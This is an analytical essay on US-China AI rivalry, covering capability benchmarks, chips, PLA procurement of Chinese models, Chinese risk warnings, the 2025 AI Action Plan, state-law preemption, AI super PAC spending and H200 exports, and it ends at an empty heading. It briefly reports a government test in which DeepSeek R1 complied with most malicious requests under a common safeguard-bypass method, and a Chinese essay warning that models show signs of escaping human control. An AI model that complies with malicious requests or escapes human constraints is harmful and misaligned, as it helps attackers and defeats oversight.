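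The choice of test matters too. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers placed its hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

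The Chinese commentator Zhou (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI's development and governance, that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A model that leads on one such test can still be well behind at carrying out an attack.

Analysts disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Zhou thinks it is still narrowing. CFR suggested in the spring that it might be widening, because American companies use their own AI to develop the next model faster. CAISI's chart can't resolve the disagreement because it compares publicly released models. If American companies hold back their strongest systems, the real gap is larger than the chart shows.

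A measured gap of eight months may be the wrong number for anyone considering a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. Chinese labs would slow down too if much of their progress comes from copying, because there would be less to copy, but they would soon catch up if most of it is homegrown. No published estimate of the gap in months separates these two sources of progress.

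### Chips, money and electricity

China's clearest weakness is chips, although many of the striking figures come from Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls. Anthropic put Huawei's 2026 output at 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, citing an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps. That figure is a forecast for two companies, not a count of the chips in each country. Including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would widen the gap, while including Huawei's Chinese competitors and the American chips that Chinese labs buy, rent or smuggle would narrow it.

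Chinese chipmakers can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and they can't yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the American controls, so the controls can't be the only reason it wants to make its own chips.

Anthropic also cites executives at leading Chinese labs who say that a shortage of compute is holding them back. One executive at a large cloud company described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge." The executives are better sources on this than Anthropic because they are describing their own difficulties, but they may also want the US government to let them buy more chips.

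Private AI investment is even more lopsided, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web, which cites Stanford. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Even with that money included, China's total would still be far smaller.

China does better on electricity. Stanford's index ranks it ahead in energy infrastructure, and Zhou reports a common industry view that power is replacing chips as the main limit on growth. Cheap power makes it more practical to run larger numbers of less efficient chips, though it can't replace missing ones.

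### The companies and the party-state

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Moonshot is a start-up whose investors include Alibaba. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University and has raised money from funds backed by several city governments, so of the four it has the most visible financial ties to the state. All four compete for customers, and none is a government laboratory.

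China's government can compel the country's AI companies to cooperate with it. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, and a company that refused would have little legal protection. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to keep their services in line with "core socialist values" and to undergo a security assessment if those services could influence public opinion.

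CAISI found evidence of the political controls when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Controls on other dangers looked weaker. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

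In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that calls the free release of model weights a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The Republican chairmen compare it to the spread of Huawei's cheap equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove from American phone networks.

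Besides any state support, Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. A little-known developer can win users by giving its model away and then charge for hosting it. The committees found that Americans adopt these models for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price. Blocking Chinese models wouldn't give American buyers a cheap substitute.

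Chinese AI companies have continued to release models openly. By September, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all published the full weights of their flagship models, according to Zhou. Anthropic had written in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private.

### What the Chinese military has bought

The joint House report also contains some of the most specific public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It draws on military purchasing notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) both summarize. A Reuters investigation, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), used academic papers and patents instead. The main claims rest on quite different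 kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network (October 2024) | Procurement notice |
| It wanted servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system (January 2026) | Procurement notice |
| It specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" (July 2026) | Procurement notice |
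| It explored Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks for software development | House report, as ChinaTechNews summarizes it |
| People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August 2026 | House committees |
| Zhipu's research advances China's military modernization | The US Commerce Department, which restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025 |
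| DeepSeek has willingly supported military and intelligence operations | An unnamed State Department official, speaking to Reuters in June 2025 |
| The PLA deploys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyber offense | Anthropic, a rival company |
| Military researchers trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents |

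The procurement notices are the best evidence because the military wrote them for its own purposes, but they show only what it wanted to buy, not how it used what it bought. IANS reports that the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The notices are even less informative about the developers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an army can run them without the company's help or knowledge. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool on Meta's Llama. Their use of the model did not mean that Meta was working for the Chinese military.

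The visits to Zhipu would be better evidence of cooperation, but the committees concluded with only "moderate confidence" that the military unit has a line of communication to Zhipu, and they do not say what the visitors talked about. The most serious accusation in the table is that DeepSeek helped willingly, and the only public evidence for it is the word of an anonymous State Department official. The July notice gives some support to Anthropic's claim about cyber offense, at least on training. Anthropic's claim about drone swarms appeared in a paper that argues for tighter controls on Chinese labs, so it needs confirmation from someone with less at stake.

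Despite those doubts, the PLA clearly wants commercial AI for both fighting and paperwork. ChinaTechNews lists the cyber range and medical record generation among the uses. The Pentagon buys American models for a similar mix of purposes. The PLA's interest supports the narrower China argument, that the Chinese military benefits when Chinese models improve, but it doesn't show that Beijing is trying to reach superhuman AI first.

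### AI+ and what Beijing wants

China's stated strategy focuses mostly on putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan set targets of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a safety report from a Chinese government research institute, describes the aim as a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to applications, which lead to more innovation.

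The current five-year plan (2026–2030) continues this approach. The Communist Party's proposals for it, published in October 2025, call for fully implementing AI+, seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, and taking extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Beijing is competing, but these documents define success mainly by how widely and productively China uses AI.

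Several scholars accept this emphasis as sincere, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticizes the race story. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places AI in a longer history in which China has treated science as a primary means of development and state-building. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that other researchers often describe the Chinese approach as "frugal innovation," self-reliance, or state-controlled innovation and diffusion. None of these labels suggests a rush to build a single decisive AI system.

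*Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University, interprets the same policies differently. It argues that China is pursuing general intelligence not only through ever larger language models but also by putting AI into factories and cities, where systems can learn from the physical world. If this is right, a robot on a Wuhan production line is evidence both that China is spreading AI through its economy and that it is pursuing general AI, and the usual contrast between the two is partly false.

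The companies are more openly ambitious than the government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea." The public statements fit jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

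The diffusion reading describes the government better, at least for now. A state that expected superintelligence within a few years would have good reason to pool its scarce chips in one project, and there is no public sign that Beijing has done so. This gives Washington only limited reassurance, because Chinese leaders could change their minds faster than the United States could build up a lead, and a private lab could develop a dangerous system without a national plan. The AI+ plan gives the state a way to use such a system quickly.

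### Warnings and new controls

Chinese leaders also worry about losing control, though they often mean the party's control. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve that control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) suggests that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

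In July, President Xi Jinping compared AI to a horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, added that without reins AI could become a wild horse beyond human control.

On November 16 the party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further, publishing *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally (Qing, 2026). Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, or even threaten human survival. American researchers who worry about superintelligence make almost the same argument.

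Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. In the same post, jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

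The rest of the essay also supports a cautious reading. The warning is one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author does not propose slowing down, but recommends that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, and that governments leave industry room to experiment while keeping AI under human control. The author also accuses "individual countries" of damaging trust through unilateral export controls, which plainly means the United States. The essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so Beijing may have had a diplomatic reason to sound concerned.

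But the sentence was probably deliberate. Eleven days later Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article on the journal's website, repeated the essay's section on risks, including the warning about human survival, and left out the complaint about export controls. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that influential members of China's AI policy community have privately described growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing development as one response. It stresses that the wider community has not embraced the idea.

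On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. There is no text yet, so it is unclear whether the law will deal with loss of control or mainly extend the existing rules on content.

On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry issues a final list, companies must register exports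 of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls don't fully fit either reading. The government would have little reason to restrict exports of Chinese AI if it only wanted the world to depend on it. But it still lets companies publish model weights, which it would hardly do if its only aim were to protect a strategic secret. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreign companies could therefore keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded, but Beijing might gain a say over whether they get future models.

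## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration was writing its AI strategy while Beijing prepared its AI+ plan. President Trump ordered the strategy on January 23, 2025, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas in February. In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses. Several frontier developers also released their own, so readers can compare their March requests with what the administration announced in July.

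### What the companies asked for

OpenAI (2025) made five requests and tied each to China. The first was relief from state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they helped China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department, which would test models and share intelligence about threats. Companies that joined would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier. In a footnote, it acknowledged that preempting state laws would require an act of Congress.

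OpenAI's second request was that the government defend its view that training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use," which needs no permission or payment. It argued that Chinese developers would use the material anyway, and that if American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over." Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to pay for data. Chinese labs' disregard for copyright would put American labs at some disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage depends on what licenses would cost, and OpenAI gave no estimate.

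The other three requests were less contentious:

- **Exports.** OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's three tiers of countries for chip exports but move more countries into the top tier. China would remain shut out.
- **Infrastructure.** It asked for faster permits, tax credits, loans, government commitments to buy compute, and a "National Transmission Highway Act" to build power lines and gas pipelines.
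- **Government adoption.** It said federal security reviews took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, and wanted a faster route. It also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data. China, it noted, had ambitious targets for using AI in its own administration and military.

Anthropic (2025) asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of powerful models, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It also wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and use AI for it. It closed by hoping that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries." Anthropic did not ask for preemption of state laws. It thought the government should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks.

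Google invoked China less than the other developers did. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) described a "global AI competition" but named China only in a passage about patents. Google wanted preemption of state laws, fair use and "balanced" export controls, and complained that the Biden administration's chip rules burdened American cloud companies.

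Meta mostly defended its right to give models away. In the submission it gave to Platformer, it wrote that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before it was widely known. He's right about the timing. Altman, for example, had asked for data centers and clearer export rules in his 2024 op-ed. DeepSeek is therefore a poor explanation of why the companies wanted these policies, though it could still be a good reason for the government to adopt them.

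### What the administration adopted

The White House published its strategy, *Winning the Race* (2025), on July 23, 2025. The introduction compares the contest with China and others to the space race. The plan is not formally binding, according to *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), so "Adopted" in the table below means only that the administration recommended a measure, whether or not an agency carried it out. The comparison uses the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

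| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds | Altered |
| Treat training on copyrighted work as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Ignored |
| Sell American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | Export packages that combine chips, models and software | Adopted |
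| Keep three tiers of countries for chip exports | OpenAI | No tiers | Ignored |
| Tighten chip controls | Anthropic | Location checks on chips, more enforcement, new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment | Adopted in part |
| Speed up permits for data centers and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | New exemptions from environmental review, use of federal land | Adopted |
| Build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | A general commitment to expand the grid | Altered |
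| Tax credits and government commitments to buy compute | OpenAI | Nothing | Ignored |
| Give federal workers AI tools | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Access for all employees whose work could benefit | Adopted |
| Pay for custom models trained on classified data | OpenAI | Secure data centers and classified computing, but no custom models | Altered |
| Test frontier models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with developers | Adopted |
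| Support open models | Meta, OpenAI | A "supportive environment" for open models | Adopted |

The companies did best on construction, government adoption and testing, and less well where they wanted the law to exempt them from other people's claims. The plan left out copyright, but at the launch event Trump took the companies' side and used their argument. He said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from, and that China doesn't do it.

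Company leaders were pleased. Meta's Joel Kaplan called the plan "incredibly important," according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations "reflect" its submission, but it also asked for stricter export controls and standards for transparency. Anthropic is right that the two overlap, but "reflect" also suggests that its submission helped cause the overlap.

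### Whether the companies' arguments shaped the plan

The timing fits, since the plan came out four months after the submissions, and some details match too. OpenAI had suggested new exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of federal projects and permits, and the administration proposed new exemptions for data centers.

The shared reasoning is much weaker evidence than it looks, because officials had used it first and at least some of the resemblance comes from companies repeating it back to them. Trump's January order made it national policy to enhance America's "global AI dominance." Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February that heavy regulation could paralyze the technology. OpenAI quoted the order at the top of its submission and Vance in the first paragraph. It also endorsed several ways of financing data centers that it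 described as "already proposed by this Administration."

The shock over DeepSeek doesn't explain the decision to write a strategy very well either. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, but American technology stocks didn't plunge until January 27, four days after Trump's order. The shock more plausibly explains why the submissions and the plan sound so urgent.

Other groups had asked for the same things. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, submitted proposals for easier data center permits, support for open models, testing of models for national security risks, and better enforcement of export controls (IFP, 2025). A bipartisan House task force had made 89 recommendations in December 2024, many of which align with the plan, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). Without the frontier developers' submissions, the administration would probably still have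 published a plan about building data centers and beating China.

Model testing is the best evidence of company influence, because the companies seem to have wanted something that officials didn't. In Paris, Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and by March the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was being gutted, Platformer reported. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve it. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said it would be industry's main point of contact for testing. The plan then gave the center a large role in evaluating models for cyber and biological risks. The center's new role is close to what OpenAI proposed, though national security officials had their own reasons to want the tests.

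Meta has a reasonable case on open models. According to Semafor, companies like Meta had campaigned for them because the Biden administration seemed less friendly to the idea. The AI Action Plan argued that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value," which is very close to Meta's argument. That September, GSA (2025) announced an arrangement to make Meta's Llama models available across the government and said it supported the plan's objectives.

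### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, while the administration was still drafting its plan, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In March, OpenAI had proposed something narrower: relief from rules on frontier model security for companies that cooperated with federal testing. The House bill would have given relief to all companies without requiring anything in return.

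Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the moratorium, according to the Financial Times. Chip Pickering, who heads a trade group that represents such companies, told the newspaper that the moratorium was important in the race against China. Ted Cruz, who led the push for it in the Senate, made the same argument. Altman told Cruz's committee in May that complying with 50 sets of rules was hard to imagine and would slow American companies down.

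But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024, before these companies made their submissions. He described it as a "learning period" for AI policy. The companies' lobbying is therefore better evidence of why the proposal advanced so far than of its origin.

Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and groups that wanted to protect children and musicians. Most didn't dispute that America should beat China, but they objected to Congress blocking state laws without replacing them. Amodei agreed in a June 2025 New York Times op-ed. He called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years, and proposed a national transparency standard that could replace state laws once Congress had passed it.

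The China argument supports a single federal law at least as well as it supports the moratorium. Chinese developers are also regulated, through Beijing's security assessments and censorship. If 50 different state laws would slow American companies down, one federal law would solve the problem. A moratorium with no federal law would also solve it, but it would remove the protections in those state laws, and supporters needed to explain why beating China required that. They could answer that Congress would never agree on a federal law while the states were free to act, but that answer doesn't depend on competition with China.

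Cruz tried to win votes by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money, then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The administration published its plan three weeks later, with much softer language on state laws. Under the plan, federal agencies should limit funding where a state's AI rules might make that funding less effective, but the government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive." The Institute for Law & AI praised the plan for rejecting the "maximalist position" that the Senate had just voted down. The companies had asked for something stronger and the administration had been sympathetic, so the Senate vote is the most likely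 reason for the retreat.

### The December 2025 executive order

The retreat ended in November 2025, when Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that without one "China will easily catch us." Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," which described the United States as being in a race with adversaries and state regulation as an obstacle to winning it.

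As OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote, a president can't cancel state laws on his own, so the order worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on their own purchases of AI.

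Much of the order expands on the July plan, in which the administration had already proposed considering state rules in funding decisions and having the Federal Communications Commission look for conflicts between those rules and its own authority. The order doesn't closely resemble OpenAI's proposal, since it leaves out the voluntary partnership and a company could benefit without letting the government test anything. The exemptions, especially the one for child safety, seem to be a response to the people who had defeated the moratorium.

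The evidence that companies influenced preemption is therefore mixed. OpenAI and Google asked for it before the government acted, and officials used the same China argument. But the administration had opposed "onerous" regulation from its first week, the terms were not the ones OpenAI had requested, and the one frontier developer that opposed the moratorium had made the China argument as forcefully as anyone. The companies brought money and respectable supporters to the preemption effort, but it's harder to show that the president got the idea from them.

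### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, which surprised people who remembered Amodei's opposition to the moratorium, though he had accepted in his op-ed that a federal standard could replace state ones. The dispute was over whether Anthropic's standard was strong enough to justify overriding state laws.

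Safety advocates considered Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the organizations that evaluate models would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test is demanding because the evidence may be clear only after a company has released the model. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

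Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a different federal arrangement, with a regulatory organization for frontier AI modeled on existing bodies such as those that state supreme courts oversee. It argues that less capable AI needs no new federal regime that would duplicate existing law. Both companies now accept some federal oversight of the most capable models, but each has proposed terms it could accept.

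### Lobbying and campaign money

The developers' lobbying budgets were small when this fight began. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Far larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

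Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but that money may still free the group to spend other donations on campaigns.

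AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety requirements on frontier developers. Leading the Future spent heavily against his run for Congress, and Public First spent even more to support it. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a co-author of a law it disliked, but it didn't get a friendlier candidate.

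After that, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says violates disclosure rules.

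The networks' largest investment in a competitive general election race was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. Democrats won control of Congress, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes partly to anger about data centers. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans its own side had backed also lost.

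These results don't prove that the money was wasted. Super PACs tend to spend in close races, where their candidates might have lost by more without help. A donor can also support a sure winner to have a grateful member of Congress later. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, observes that the crypto and AI industries' super PACs had a perfect record only where the outcome was never in doubt, and Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. It finished with just over $20 million left. If the new Congress takes up preemption, the votes of those safe-seat members will be a better test of what the money bought than the election results.

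## Limits on China's access to American chips and models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tighter enforcement of chip controls. Less than five months later, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China a much better chip than any China could legally buy at the time. Supporters and opponents of the decision both said they wanted to keep the United States ahead, but they disagreed about how China would act with or without the chips.

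### What Huang and Amodei predict

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that refusing to sell chips to China leads China to develop its own. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. On his account, customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and experience to improve, and programmers then write for Huawei's software. He expected China to end up with a full set of its own technology to use and export, and the United States to lose the revenue and its hold over Chinese AI companies.

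Anthropic argues that Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap soon, however much customers pay them, because they lack the best manufacturing equipment, so every advanced chip Nvidia sells to China adds to what Chinese labs can do and shortens the American lead. Dario Amodei made this point in January 2026 when he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to dig.watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*, he accepted that spreading American technology abroad may have made sense for telecoms equipment but thought the strategic consequences of AI were far greater. The comparison depends heavily on his forecast that a data center will soon hold a decisive concentration of intelligence. If that forecast is wrong, the H200, the chip in question, is a general-purpose product that Chinese companies would mostly use to run chatbots, shopping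 sites and video apps.

Both predictions could come true, at different times. Refusing to sell chips to China might leave it short of compute until 2030 and also give it a stronger chip industry in 2035. Amodei expects the decisive period within a few years, so he can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry later. Someone who expects the contest to last decades has more reason to agree with Huang.

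Each man's policy also suits his company. A ban would cost Anthropic little, since it doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies.

### From the first controls to the H200

The Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions that stayed within the limits. When the administration tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which was even slower.

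In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but never fully defined one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

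The Trump administration also reversed itself on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a license, which stopped sales. In July, after Huang met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Huang's argument more bluntly, saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack." Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the chip.

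Trump met President Xi that autumn, and in December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the sales. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the government's measure of a chip's processing power, more than six times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to export the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, subject to security conditions.

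The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia pays the tariff when it brings them into the United States, before the chips go on to China. They take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Nvidia has a stronger claim to have changed policy than any frontier developer had with the AI Action Plan. Nvidia asked for something specific, the government reversed course to allow it, and a cabinet secretary then defended the reversal with Nvidia's reasoning. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the January decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. But both reversals also came during trade talks with Beijing, and officials linked the H20 to China's exports of rare-earth minerals. Trump may have wanted something to trade, and Nvidia may have given him a respectable reason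 to trade it. He still refused to approve Blackwell, Nvidia's next, better generation of chips.

### How many chips arrived

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, so the approvals may have covered up to a million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

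Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200 chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August. By then Beijing was the obstacle. It was licensing imports case by case and, James reports, made the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

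On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter ending October 25, and was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why shipments had stopped. The sales came to about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter. The company's forecasts now assume no such sales to China.

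Reuters also reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would buy about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The lower figure fits reports that several companies had received 10,000 apiece. The other chips may not count as sales yet, or the Reuters estimate may be too high. If the estimate is even half right, though, Beijing now makes the most important decision about H200s in China.

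### What the evidence says about the two predictions

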